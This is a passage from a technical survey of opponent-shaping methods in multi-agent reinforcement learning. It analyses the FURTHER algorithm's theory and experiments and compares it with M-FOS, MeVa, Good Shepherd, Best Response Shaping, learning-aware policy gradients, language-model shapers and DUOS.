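| One farsighted agent | How the others learn | Its own actions |

A farsighted agent controls the least. It has no money to offer, so it has to change the others' experience through its own play and accept any lost payoff itself. Suppose i hunts stag in every round against a naive gradient learner j that starts at Hare, again with a step size of 0.05. The probability that j hunts stag rises by 0.05 per update, and i earns less than the 3 it would get from hare until that probability reaches 3/4. This takes 15 updates, over which i gives up a total of 24, compared with the 17 that the mediator spends on both hunters. After that, i earns up to 1 more per round than it would from hare, but it has to predict j's learning well enough to know that this gain will come.

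## The FURTHER algorithm and its tests

FURTHER (a loose acronym of "fully reinforcing active influence with average reward") is an algorithm for steering other learners without being told how they learn. Agent i sees only states, everyone's actions and its own rewards. Kim and colleagues introduced FURTHER in the same 2022 paper as active Markov games. They first worked out how i should improve its policy if it knew the other agents' policies and update functions, then replaced everything i can't see with estimates from neural networks.

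### A value that includes the others' next policies

A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the next reward plus the value of whatever situation follows. FURTHER applies this to the differential value, which measures later rewards against the average ρ_i, and counts the other agents' policies as part of the situation:

v_i(s, θ_−i) = E[ r_i − ρ_i + v_i(s′, θ_−i′) ].

The expectation is over everyone's actions, the next state s′ and the others' next policies θ_−i′, which come from their update functions.

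Suppose i always plays B in Bach or Stravinsky and j will switch to B after N more rounds. In the long run i averages 2. This round it earns 0, and afterwards j is one round closer to switching, so

v(N) = 0 − 2 + v(N − 1).

With v(0) = 0, this gives v(N) = −2N, which is the reward lost during the wait, as found earlier. If agent i assumed that j's policy never changed, the same value would appear on both sides of the equation, so ρ_i would have to be 0 and agent i would conclude that always playing B earns nothing.

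To improve its policy, i needs the slope of ρ_i in its own parameters. Kim and colleagues prove that

∇ρ_i = Σ μ̄(s, θ_−i) Σ ∇π(a_i | s; θ_i) π(a_−i | s; θ_−i) q_i(s, θ_−i, a).

The first sum runs over the long-run distribution of states and policies, and the second over joint actions. The last factor, q_i, is the differential value of taking joint action a now and following the usual policy afterwards.

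The proof starts by differentiating the Bellman equation, which leaves two terms, the gradients of the current value and the next value. These cancel when averaged over μ̄, because one more step of play and learning leaves μ̄ unchanged. As a result, unlike LOLA and Meta-MAPG, i never has to differentiate through another agent's update rule. Its influence on the others' learning enters through q_i instead.

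In the earlier example of a copying learner, where i plays B with probability p, half of the slope of 6p − 2 comes from the immediate rewards and half from making j more likely to play B later. But the formula gives only a slope, so it still leads an agent that starts below p = 1/3 to Stravinsky.

### Inferring how the others learn

Agent i can't observe the other agents' policy parameters θ_−i or their update functions, so it uses two neural networks to approximate them. The encoder takes i's previous guess about the other agents and the latest transition, and produces a new guess, the latent strategy ẑ, which is a list of five numbers in the matrix games and ten in the larger tests. The decoder takes ẑ and the current state and predicts the others' actions. In effect, i uses ẑ in place of θ_−i and the encoder in place of the others' update functions.

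Both networks train to maximise

Σ [ log p(a_−i | s, ẑ) − 0.01 × KL(new guess, previous guess) ],

where the sum runs over recent steps. The first term is larger when the decoder gives a high probability to the actions that the others actually took. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to discourage sudden changes in the guess. Kim and colleagues derive the objective as a lower bound on the log-probability of the observed actions. The derivation gives the second term a weight of 1, but they reduced it to 0.01 to balance the training.

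An agent's current actions may be a poor indication of how close it is to changing them. A Q-learner with estimates of 20 for S and 0 for B chooses S just as often as one with estimates of 2 and 1.9, but the second will switch after two more misses. The decoder can predict both learners' next actions equally well without distinguishing between them. Distinguishing them can reduce the training loss only because the encoder trains on sequences, in which tracking j's misses helps to predict the switch.

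The sequence therefore has to be long enough to include the switch. Kim and colleagues limited it to a batch of recent interactions, 256 in Bach or Stravinsky and 64 in the other two matrix games. An opponent whose policy shifts over many thousands of rounds would hardly change in a window of 64.

### Learning what to do

The rest of FURTHER adapts soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) estimate their value. FURTHER's actor chooses i's action from the state and the latent strategy. It has two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because learned values tend to come out too high. The critics train together with a single learned number for ρ_i to reduce the squared error

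( r_i − ρ_i + v_i(s′, ẑ′) − q_i(s, ẑ, a) )².

Here v_i(s′, ẑ′) is the average of q_i over i's own policy and the decoder's prediction of the others' actions, plus α times the entropy of i's policy. Entropy measures randomness. With two actions, it is 0 when i always chooses the same one and 0.69 when i chooses each with equal probability. The entropy bonus keeps i exploring and is why the method is called "soft".

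It can also affect which equilibrium i reaches. Kim and colleagues set α to 0.4 in Bach or Stravinsky. In the copying example, the slope then becomes

6p − 2 + 0.4 ln((1 − p)/p),

and the boundary between the two concerts moves from p = 0.33 to about 0.27. An agent that starts at p = 0.3 now climbs to Bach instead of sliding to Stravinsky. The bonus happens to help here, but for a reason that has nothing to do with farsightedness.

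At every time step, each FURTHER agent does the following:

1. It chooses an action using the state and its current guess ẑ.
2. It observes the joint action, its reward and the next state, and the encoder produces a new guess.
3. It stores the transition, with both guesses, in a replay buffer.
4. It updates its critics and ρ_i, then its actor, then its encoder and decoder.
5. It moves a second, slowly changing copy of the critics a little towards the current ones. This copy supplies v_i(s′, ẑ′), so that the target doesn't jump with every update.

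No agent needs another's parameters or rewards, and there is no central trainer.

Old transitions normally mislead an agent in a multi-agent setting because the other agents' policies have changed since. In an active Markov game, they stay useful as long as ẑ records the others' policies at the time. But the encoder keeps changing as it trains, so the same five numbers in ẑ may represent different policies by the time the agent uses them. In the matrix games, Kim and colleagues found that training the actor and critics on only the most recent transition worked better.

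The version of FURTHER for large groups uses the mean-field method, in which an agent tracks its neighbours' average action instead of each neighbour's action. With 49 other agents and 21 actions each, there are about 6 × 10⁶⁴ combinations of the others' actions, but the average is a list of 21 frequencies. The encoder and decoder predict a single latent strategy and mean action for the neighbourhood.

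### Where the code departs from the theory

| In the theory | In FURTHER |
|---|---|
| Agent i chooses both a policy and an update function | The objective treats i's policy as fixed |
| Long-run behaviour can cycle with any period k | k = 1 |
| Values depend on the others' true policies | Values depend on a guess from recent play |
| Agent i's policy responds to the state | It responds to the state and the guess |
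| Agent i maximises its average reward | It maximises average reward plus an entropy bonus |

"Fixed" in the first row means that each update moves agent i's policy towards the one that would earn the most if i kept it for ever. The policy still changes throughout training. Kim and colleagues say that accounting for i's own future learning is computationally intractable, and they leave it to later work.

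If ẑ captures everything relevant about a single learner with a fixed update rule and finitely many policies, i loses nothing from this, because it then faces a one-agent problem. The second-to-last row of the table helps here, since a fixed policy that takes ẑ as an input can still hold out at one stage of j's learning and act differently at another.

When two FURTHER agents interact, each is part of the other's environment and neither has a fixed update rule in the required sense. Agent j's next policy depends on its critics, encoder and replay buffer, and agent i would have to infer all of these from j's actions. The two agents may also have no pair of fixed policies to converge to. *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* notes that a Markov game with average rewards may have no Nash equilibrium in stationary policies.

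Setting k = 1 may matter less than it appears to, because sampling evenly from all the steps in a cycle gives the average distribution μ̄, which is enough to determine ρ_i. For longer cycles, Kim and colleagues suggest sampling k consecutive steps at a time, but they didn't test this.

Kim told Zewe (2022), in *A far-sighted approach to machine learning*, that the team had to "make some assumptions to get it to work in practice". Zewe describes the inference module as guessing other agents' learning algorithms. That description is generous, because the module is a network that predicts the next few actions from a short window of play, although a good enough prediction would serve the same purpose.

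### What FURTHER was up against

Kim and colleagues ran each test with 20 random seeds and reported means with 95% confidence intervals. They compared FURTHER with four other methods:

| Method | What it models | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|
| LILI | The others' next strategies | Discounted reward |
| MASAC | The others' current policies | Discounted reward |
| DRON | The others' current strategies | Discounted reward |
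| MOA | Its influence on the others' actions | Discounted reward plus a bonus for influence |

MASAC, a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, has an advantage over FURTHER because it can use the other agents' actual policies during training. DRON adds a model of the opponent to a deep Q-learning network. Results for DRON and MOA cover only the three matrix games.

The LILI in these tests is FURTHER with one line changed. FURTHER trains its critics toward the target r_i − ρ_i + v_i, while this version of LILI uses r_i + γv_i, with γ set to 0.99. It also makes a new prediction at every step, whereas the original LILI predicted one strategy for each interaction. The design is good for isolating the effect of average reward, which was its purpose, but it is weaker evidence of how FURTHER compares with LILI as Xie and colleagues built it.

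The tests don't compare FURTHER with LOLA, Meta-MAPG or M-FOS, although Kim and colleagues cite all three. This is a serious omission because their main complaint about earlier work is that it accounts for only a few future updates, and none of the four baselines has that limitation. LILI considers an infinite, discounted future, and the others don't model future updates. LOLA would have been awkward to use against a Q-learner because it assumes a gradient learner with a known step size, but that was not an obstacle in matching pennies. M-FOS would probably have been the hardest competitor, since it also learns how to influence a long series of updates.

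### Bach or Stravinsky against a Q-learner

Agent j was the Q-learner described earlier (learning rate 0.5, discount factor 0.9, constant exploration rate 0.05), and its initial estimates favoured S. Agent i learned over 40,000 steps.

FURTHER consistently ended at Bach, its preferred equilibrium. LILI often ended at Stravinsky, and MASAC did worse than either. DRON and MOA generally fell short of FURTHER too. (Because j never stops exploring, it plays S about 2.5% of the time even after it has switched, so the most i can average by always playing B is about 1.95.)

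According to Kim and colleagues, FURTHER learned to earn nothing for a while because the wait was temporary, whereas LILI settled for Stravinsky. They report that LILI fell short for every value of γ they tried. If their explanation is right, the wait must have been too long for LILI's discount factor. At γ = 0.99, a discounting agent should accept a wait of up to 68 rounds.

The wait is easy to estimate if j keeps one value for each action. Suppose its value for S starts at 20, the discounted value of receiving 2 every round at j's discount factor of 0.9, and its value for B starts at 0. If i always plays B, j's value for S falls by 5% each time j plays S. Half of j's exploratory moves are B, so it tries B about once in 40 rounds.

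For example, suppose j first tries B after 28 misses. By then its estimate for S has dropped to 4.8, and its estimate for B jumps from 0 to 0.5 + 0.45 × 4.8, or about 2.6. Twelve misses later, its estimate for S has fallen below 2.6 and j switches, after about 40 rounds in total. Averaged over j's random exploration, the switch takes about 50 rounds. The starting estimate has little effect, since starting S at 1 instead of 20 shortens the average only to about 40.

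Either wait is within the 68-round limit at γ = 0.99. Taking the variation in the wait into account, holding out is worth about 1.3 times as much as staying at Stravinsky, and the two are equal at γ ≈ 0.98. An agent that was good at maximising LILI's objective would therefore have held out for Bach, as FURTHER did.

This conclusion depends on whether j keeps separate estimates for each state, which in these games is the previous joint action. If it does, it would have to learn to play B both after a miss and after a successful round at Bach. After learning only the first, it would alternate between B and S, and i would earn 2 every other round. This second stage could easily last a couple of hundred rounds. If j started with the same estimates in every state and γ were 0.99, always playing B would be worth only about 0.8 times as much to i as staying at Stravinsky.

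Starting estimates can matter more when learners have this kind of memory. *Symmetric solution of the Bellman optimality equation for repeated harmony game* (2026) paired two Q-learners that also observed the previous joint action. When all their estimates started at zero, they usually learned to cooperate in every situation. To study two other strategies, the experimenters had to give the learners starting estimates that favoured those strategies.

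### Why LILI failed

Even with the longer wait, a high enough discount factor makes Bach the better choice. At γ = 0.999, always playing B, counting the stage in which j alternates, is worth about 1.7 times as much as staying. So if LILI still fell short as γ approached 1, its objective can't have been the reason.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation. As γ approached 1, LILI's learning became unstable and its temporal-difference errors (the gaps between the critics' estimates and their training targets) grew. So at low values of γ it would have made sense for LILI to choose Stravinsky, and at high values it may have been unable to learn that Bach was better.

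The errors grow partly because discounted values are about ten times larger at γ = 0.999 than at 0.99. FURTHER's critics don't have this problem, because subtracting ρ_i from each reward removes the large constant that all the discounted values share.

A third version of the algorithm could have separated the two explanations. Its critics would be trained toward r_i − ρ_i + γv_i, which keeps LILI's discount factor but removes most of the large constant. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change which policy has the highest discounted value, so this agent would be exactly as short-sighted as LILI. If it also ended at Stravinsky, the discount factor would be the cause. If it reached Bach, FURTHER's advantage in this test would be that its target is easier to learn, which is useful but a weaker argument for caring about the limit.

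### A shared goal

The second test paired each method with a copy of itself in a game where both agents always receive the same reward:

| Coordination game | j plays U | j plays D |
|---|---|---|
| i plays U | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| i plays D | 0, 0 | 8, 8 |

Over 5,000 steps, pairs of FURTHER agents consistently reached (D, D). LILI did better than MASAC, but pairs using either method could end at (U, U). Kim and colleagues again blame this on short-sightedness.

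If two agents are at (U, U) and one switches to D and waits for the other to follow, it gives up 4 per round until the other switches and gains 4 per round after that. As in Bach or Stravinsky, the payoff of the good outcome is exactly twice that of the poor one, so the longest worthwhile wait is also 68 rounds at γ = 0.99.

This game is easy for equilibrium selection, however, because (D, D) is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. An agent that deviates alone from (U, U) loses 4, and one that deviates alone from (D, D) loses 8, so the products of the two agents' losses are 16 and 64. The two criteria agree in any game with two agents, two actions, identical payoffs for both agents and one equilibrium better than the other. Deviating alone from either equilibrium leads to the same two mismatched outcomes, so the losses are larger from the equilibrium with the higher payoff.

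Even naive gradient learners usually do well in this game. An agent prefers D whenever the other plays D more than a third of the time, and two learners with equal step sizes reach (D, D) from seven-ninths of all starting points, including when both start by choosing uniformly at random. When MASAC or LILI ends at (U, U) in this game, noisy learning is at least as likely to be the cause as a short horizon.

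The stag hunt would have been a better test, because its risk-dominant equilibrium has the lower payoff. Kim and colleagues didn't include it. They also didn't report what happens when two FURTHER agents play Bach or Stravinsky, where each would have a reason to wait for the other to give in.

### Matching pennies

In the third test, FURTHER played a million rounds of matching pennies against each baseline. Kim and colleagues kept a running total of FURTHER's reward minus its opponent's. FURTHER earned more than both LILI and MASAC, and its lead was larger against MASAC, which doesn't model its opponent's learning.

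The lead was small relative to the number of rounds. The plot of the running total goes up to about 60,000. Each win adds 2 to the total and each loss subtracts 2, so a lead of 60,000 means FURTHER won 51.5% of the rounds. The version of the plot that includes DRON and MOA goes up to about 150,000, which corresponds to winning just under 54% of the rounds.

No agent can keep a positive average payoff in this game against a no-regret learner, so a lasting lead requires a predictable opponent. FURTHER's steady lead over a million rounds is therefore evidence that it exploited something in how the others learned. It is weaker evidence that considering opponents' limiting policies helps, since an agent could gain the same lead by predicting its opponent's next move well.

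The entropy bonus, weighted by α = 0.35 in this game, probably reduced the lead. If i knew that j would play heads 60% of the time, i could earn 0.2 per round by always playing heads. With the bonus, and ignoring any effect on j's learning, i would play heads only about 76% of the time and earn 0.1.

Some later agents have exploited their opponents far more thoroughly. Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language-model agents to shape other language-model agents in the same game, and their shapers averaged 0.98 per round, which means they won 99% of the time. The result was the same whether the opponent's initial policy was close to the fair-coin equilibrium or far from it. This shows that some learners are much more exploitable than LILI and MASAC were here, but not that the method is better than FURTHER, because the opponents and training procedure were quite different.

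### Sumo wrestling and a battle

RoboSumo is a simulated contest between two four-legged robots that try to push each other out of a ring. Each robot controls eight joints and receives 128 numbers describing its own body and some of its opponent's state, but not the opponent's speed or limb positions. It earns a reward of 5 for winning and smaller rewards for approaching the opponent and pushing it away from the centre.

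FURTHER won 60.6% of its contests against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC, averaged over the whole period while both robots were learning. The 3.3-point gap fits the idea that modelling an opponent's learning makes an agent harder to beat, but it is small, and Kim and colleagues give no uncertainty intervals for the two rates.

These results show that FURTHER works with continuous actions and partial observations, but not that it won by steering its opponent's learning. It could also have won by learning better footwork or, since the results are averaged over the whole run, just by learning faster. A more informative test would have the LILI robots that trained against FURTHER and those that trained against MASAC wrestle the same new opponent. If FURTHER had steered its opponents into bad habits, they should do worse than the robots that trained against MASAC.

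The largest test was a battle on a grid between two teams of 25 agents. Each agent saw a 13-by-13 patch of the grid around it and chose from 21 moves and attacks. It earned a reward of 5 for killing an opponent and 0.2 for an attack, and lost 0.1 for dying and 0.005 for each time step. One team used the mean-field version of FURTHER and the other used a mean-field version of LILI. All 50 agents learned separately, without sharing parameters.

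The FURTHER team outperformed the LILI team. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence for the limiting perspective, but influence over the others' learning seems unlikely to explain the result in a battle of this size, because each agent supplies only a small part of what any other agent experiences, and the mean-field version tracks the neighbourhood's average behaviour, not any individual's learning. The average-reward target may instead have made learning more reliable, as it may have in Bach or Stravinsky.

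The tests give good evidence that replacing a discounted target with an average-reward one improved this algorithm, because the change helped in all five settings with the rest of the method unchanged. The evidence that it helped because agents looked further ahead is much weaker, and comes almost entirely from one game against one Q-learner.

### After 2022

No independent replication of these experiments or direct comparison of FURTHER with a later method seems to have appeared by late 2026. Kim's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Effective Learning in Non-Stationary Multiagent Environments*, treats influence over where policies converge as a separate topic from learning to adapt to other agents' changes, which his work on meta-learning addresses.

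Later research on influencing other learners has mostly used different methods. LOQA (2024) assumes that opponents are Q-learners and tries to change their estimates of the value of different actions, which makes it an obvious candidate for the Bach or Stravinsky test. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) shares that aim but doesn't differentiate through the opponent's policy. Instead, it gives agents an additional reward for pushing the opponent's estimates in the right direction, so they can be trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

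Another method, Advantage Alignment, is closer to FURTHER in its ambitions. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets it out, the method changes how i scores its actions. With one opponent, the score for a joint action a at time t is

A_i(s_t, a_t) + βγ × (discounted sum of i's past advantages) × A_j(s_t, a_t).

An advantage, A, is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in the same state. The second term favours actions that are good for j when recent play has gone better than usual for i, and actions that are bad for j when it has gone worse. β sets the strength of this effect. Agent i thus rewards or punishes j for what has happened recently, and j changes its behaviour by learning from the results.

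Advantage Alignment needs an estimate of j's advantages, but no encoder or model of j's update function. It also uses a discount factor, so it is short-sighted by Kim and colleagues' standard. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies* describes it as working with continuous actions, partial observations and more than two agents, the same conditions as in FURTHER's sumo and battle tests. Comparing the two algorithms on those tasks would directly test whether estimating the other agents' learning improves performance enough to justify the added complexity.

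## Other ways to optimise over a long course of learning

FURTHER scores a policy by its average reward over an endless run. Other methods also optimise well beyond the next few updates, but they cut the run off at a fixed length, discount later updates, or directly estimate the other agent's final policy. This choice affects how long an agent will wait for a better outcome and what happens when two such agents interact.

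### A whole run of learning as one episode

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) presents M-FOS, which treats the other agent's entire course of learning as a single game, called the meta-game. One step of the meta-game is a complete episode of the original game, after which the other agent updates its policy. The state is the pair of policies from the last episode, agent i's action is its whole policy for the next episode, and its reward is the reward it receives in that episode. After T steps (100 in the matrix games), the meta-game restarts with new random policies.

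The meta-game is close to an active Markov game with one update per episode instead of one per round. The main difference is that the M-FOS objective is the sum of rewards over T updates, with no rewards counted after that. If i and j had settled on Stravinsky, i would therefore hold out for Bach only if j would switch in the first half of the run, or within 50 updates when T is 100.

M-FOS tries out rules for choosing agent i's next policy over many runs, and uses standard reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm to strengthen the rules that earn the most reward. It doesn't differentiate through j's learning, so agent i needs no model of j's update function, but it must restart j repeatedly. With the settings that Lee and colleagues list, training for one matrix game takes about 4.2 million runs.

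In the matrix games, M-FOS also takes j's policy as input. For larger games, Lu and colleagues gave it records of past play instead. SHAPER, from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), simplifies the design to one recurrent network that chooses i's actions directly. Garcia Segura and colleagues explain that the network's memory carries over from one episode to the next, so it can track changes in j's behaviour without access to j's policy.

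### Extortion

Against naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS learned extortion, a kind of policy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described and named in 2012. In a simple version, i always defects after j has defected, and cooperates with probability c after j has cooperated. If j always cooperates, i averages −c and j averages −3 + 2c. If j always defects, it gets −2, so cooperating is better for j when c is above 1/2.

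At c = 0.6, for example, i averages −0.6 and j averages −1.8. Compared with mutual defection, i gains seven times as much as j, but j still does best by cooperating. As c falls towards 1/2, i's average approaches −0.5, the most it can get in an active equilibrium.

When two agents with this policy play each other, one eventually defects by chance, the other retaliates, and before long both defect in the same round and never cooperate again. They average −2 in the long run, while two tit-for-tat agents that start by cooperating average −1.

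*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that M-FOS usually learns to exploit naive learners when it trains against them, but that two M-FOS agents learn to reciprocate when they train against each other. Lu and colleagues found that training against another M-FOS agent from the start was unstable and depended heavily on the initial policies, so they began with only naive opponents and gradually replaced them with M-FOS agents. They based this schedule on the tracing procedure, a method of equilibrium selection in which players start from shared expectations about one another and adjust until they settle on an equilibrium.

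The procedure is less reliable in the Coin Game, the grid game with coloured coins described earlier. When Lee and colleagues ran the original code on this game, only one of three runs reached the reward threshold they had set as a check.

### Leaders with a fixed policy

*The Good Shepherd* (2022) uses a simpler kind of leader, which never changes its policy while the others learn. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues let a learner take 50 gradient steps against a fixed policy, added up the leader's rewards along the way, and then adjusted the leader's policy to raise that sum. They repeated this 10,000 times. When they could not calculate the gradient of this sum, they estimated it by testing 256 slightly altered policies.

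Over infinitely many steps instead of 50, the average would be the long-run average reward of a fixed policy, which is also FURTHER's objective when it treats i's policy as fixed. Balaguer and colleagues tested their leader in 12 symmetric two-action games against alternatives that included tit-for-tat and LOLA. It did much better than all of them in the prisoner's dilemma and matched the best of them in the other 11 games.

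They also trained a leader to manage a shared investment fund for four participants. The fund grew by a factor of 1.6, and the leader decided how to divide it. With equal shares, a participant gets back only 0.4 of each unit it contributes, so it has a reason to contribute nothing. The leader's reward was the participants' average welfare over ten rounds of learning, and it learned a division rule that raised contributions.

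Balaguer and colleagues then tested this rule on 236 groups of people. Each group played under two of five rules, the leader's and four standard ones, and the leader's rule produced the most welfare. However, many participants dropped out, and they had to discard 39% of the responses because these were random substitutes.

*Best Response Shaping* (2024) skips the course of learning altogether. It trains a second network, the "detective", to approximate the best response to whatever policy i has, and then trains i against the detective. In effect, i maximises

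f_i(θ_i, θ_j*(θ_i)),

where θ_j*(θ_i) is the policy that earns j the most against θ_i. This is the Stackelberg problem for policies that can react to the past. Like average reward, it gives no weight to how long j takes to get there.

A real learner may never reach its best response. The greedy Q-learner whose estimate for cooperating starts at −25 will defect forever, even against tit-for-tat, although a detective would predict that it cooperates.

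*Best Response Shaping* suggests that training against a best response leads i to retaliate against defection, which gives a rational opponent a reason to cooperate. But extortion does that too, and it earns i almost −0.5, compared with −1 for tit-for-tat. The method therefore also trains i against copies of itself, which *Best Response Shaping* proves is equivalent to having the copies share their rewards. Given a choice between tit-for-tat and extortion with c just above 1/2, i would prefer tit-for-tat only if play against copies made up more than a third of its objective. The method's cooperation therefore comes partly from the shared rewards.

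### A value for every pair of policies

Meta-value learning, or MeVa, estimates how good each pair of policies is as a starting point for further learning. Write x for both agents' policy parameters and f_i(x) for i's expected reward with those policies. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville define i's meta-value as

V_i(x) = f_i(x) + γV_i(x′),

where x′ is the pair of policies after both agents' next updates. Each agent then follows the slope of its own meta-value:

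x_i′ = x_i + α∇_i V_i(x).

The discount factor here applies to updates, not rounds. At γ = 0.95, the effective horizon is 20 updates.

Suppose agent i changes its parameters by a small amount Δ. Its value rises by about Δ · ∇_i V_i. If i maximises this gain minus a penalty of |Δ|²/(2α) for large changes, the best choice is the gradient update, Δ = α∇_i V_i. Agent i can therefore find a good small step without searching through all possible policies. M-FOS can instead replace its whole policy at once.

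When both agents use MeVa, the updates they forecast are the ones they actually make, which isn't true of two LOLA agents.

The definition is circular, since V_i depends on x′ and x′ depends on the slope of V_i. Cooijmans and colleagues therefore train a neural network to reduce the squared error

( f_i(x) + γV_i(x′) − V_i(x) )²

along simulated courses of learning. They multiply the rewards by 1 − γ, which keeps the values from growing as γ approaches 1. (LILI lacked this correction in Kim and colleagues' tests, and its errors grew.) They also train one network on many discount factors at once. When they fixed γ at 0.95 throughout training in the prisoner's dilemma, the agents ended up defecting.

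### The Logistic Game

In the Logistic Game, each agent's policy is a single number. Let p and q be those numbers after a standard formula (the logistic function) squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1. Agent i earns 4p(2q − 1) and agent j earns 4q(2p − 1), minus a small penalty that stops the original numbers from growing without limit. Without the penalty, the extreme policies give these payoffs:

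| Logistic Game | j plays high | j plays low |
|---|---|---|
| i plays high | 4, 4 | -4, 0 |
| i plays low | 0, -4 | 0, 0 |

Both agents prefer (high, high), but neither wants to move there alone. The game resembles a stag hunt, except that neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because an agent loses 4 by deviating alone from either equilibrium.

Cooijmans and colleagues started pairs of agents from a grid of policies and recorded where they ended up. Naive learners went to whichever equilibrium was nearer. LOLA enlarged the basin of (high, high) only slightly, and a larger look-ahead step hardly helped. A higher-order version of LOLA enlarged it more at the edges of the grid but was unstable near the middle. COLA did better in both places but overshot the good equilibrium when the look-ahead step was large. With MeVa, the basin grew with the discount factor γ, and when γ was above 0.9 the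 agents reached (high, high) from every starting point on the grid.

This is probably because V includes the effects of the agents' later updates. A starting point just inside the good basin has a much higher value than one just outside it, and the network smooths this jump into a slope. Agents that start just outside the basin can then climb the slope into it, which makes the basin larger.

This is good evidence that looking further ahead can change which equilibrium learners reach. It is a cleaner test than Kim and colleagues' coordination game, where the better equilibrium was also risk-dominant. But both agents preferred the same outcome and both used MeVa, so neither had to lead a naive partner to it.

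### Scores against learners and copies

Cooijmans and colleagues also ran MeVa in repeated matrix games and re-ran M-FOS with its original code. In the first two columns of results, the naive learner's reward comes second:

| Game | MeVa against naive | M-FOS against naive | MeVa against a copy | M-FOS against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | -0.55, -2.00 | -0.56, -2.02 | -1.05 | -1.01 |
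| Matching pennies | 0.24, -0.24 | 0.20, -0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Chicken | 0.96, -0.98 | 0.97, -1.03 | -0.08 | -0.01 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both methods come close to the limit of −0.5, and the naive learner gains almost nothing from cooperating. Cooijmans and colleagues suggest that M-FOS pushes the learner below −2, which no fixed extortion policy could do for long to an opponent that responds well. But the learner's score of −2.02 has a standard error of 0.06, so it is not clearly different from −2. Matching pennies provides better evidence because extortion is impossible in a zero-sum game, so a shaper can profit only by changing its policy as the other agent learns.

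A longer horizon doesn't guarantee a higher payoff than the opponent's. LOLA looks only one update ahead, yet in chicken it earned 0.14 to MeVa's −0.23 and 0.79 to M-FOS's −1.16. It does this by tending not to swerve, so two LOLA agents sometimes crash when they play each other, and they average −1.64.

MeVa requires access to the other agent's parameters, which in these games were five numbers per policy. Cooijmans and colleagues say its main weakness is scale, because if the policies were neural networks, the value network would have to take a whole neural network as input. MeVa is also not guaranteed to preserve the Nash equilibria of the original game.

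A learned value can also extend a short forecast. For games with hidden roles, *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) forecasts how other players' beliefs about an agent will change over a few steps, then uses a learned value for everything after that.

### Learners that adapt within an episode

Learning-aware policy gradients (Meulemans and colleagues, 2025) also extend an agent's objective over many of the other agent's updates. The agent acts on its own record of play and doesn't need a model of the other's learning rule. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises the accompanying explanation of how self-interested agents come to cooperate. Training against naive learners teaches an agent to extort. When two extorting agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more.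 Agents therefore need to train with both kinds of opponent, since they would defect without naive learners.

Weis and colleagues get the same effect without separate naive learners. They train recurrent networks on the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of 100 rounds. Half of an agent's opponents are other agents in training, and half are fixed policies with random probabilities of cooperating. Nobody tells the agent which kind it is facing, so it has to work this out from the opponent's play and adapt within the episode. This adaptation replaces the naive learner's updates, and other agents can learn to exploit it.

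To test the explanation, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against only the fixed policies, then froze its parameters. The frozen agent still adapted to each new opponent within an episode, and a second agent trained against it learned to extort it. When two such extorting agents trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Agents trained against the full mixture of opponents ended up cooperating with either of two learning algorithms. They defected if the researchers told them who they were facing or removed the fixed policies from training.

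Cooperation was less stable with the more standard algorithm, an actor-critic method. When two extorting agents trained with this method played each other, they moved towards cooperation at first but sometimes fell back to mutual defection.

The other algorithm estimates the value of an action by simulating only the next 15 rounds. This can be enough because the opponent adapts within a few rounds. A slower learner requires a longer forecast, and 15 rounds would be far too short against the Q-learner that FURTHER faced.

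### Shaping language models

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted SHAPER to language models. In their experiments, both agents used Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and chose each action by producing a single token. The opponent updated its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five episodes, to maximise its total reward over all of them. The shaper's prompt included the last joint action and a running count of each outcome, so that it could keep track of the opponent's learning.

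Besides matching pennies, described earlier, the shaper played the prisoner's dilemma, where it averaged 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10. Two naive learners got 1 each. In chicken, the shaper earned 2.98 and its opponent 1.01. In the stag hunt, two naive learners ended at hare in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30, but with a shaper both agents earned 3.96.

These are large effects for a horizon of only five updates. The opponent apparently keeps what it has learned from one group of episodes to the next, so the shaper's influence can build up over hundreds of groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended with less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting, so it was not at a best response. A learner that has almost stopped defecting gets little evidence that defecting would increase its reward.

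The opponents in these experiments were all naive learners, so the results don't cover interactions between two shapers. Garcia Segura and colleagues also point out that their agents could not talk to each other, and communication might change the outcome.

### Discovering a learning rule

DUOS, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2026, learns the update function itself. After each match of 20 rounds, a small network takes as input the agent's current policy, payoff table and record of the match. For each of the five states (the start and the four possible previous joint actions), the record shows how often it occurred, how often the opponent chose each action, and what the agent earned. The network outputs a change to the probability of each action in each state. It doesn't receive the opponent's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

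In training, DUOS maximises its reward over lifetimes of up to 100 matches, each starting from a random policy. The objective averages four horizons (10, 25, 50 and 100 updates) so that the rule learns quickly and keeps performing well later. Lee and colleagues add random noise to the rule's outputs and reinforce the changes that lead to higher lifetime rewards. This avoids differentiating through any agent's learning. At first, 40% of training is against naive learners, 40% against copies of DUOS, and the rest against agents that nearly always cooperate or nearly always defect. In later rounds, they also train opponents to exploit the current rule and add them to the mixture.

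In the prisoner's dilemma, both DUOS and a naive learner began by cooperating about half the time. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues then reran the 50 matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match. The learner's cooperation in the last match fell to 14.1%, and DUOS's reward fell from 4.39 per round to 1.37. The learner must therefore have been taught to cooperate by the earlier changes in DUOS's policy, not by its final policy.

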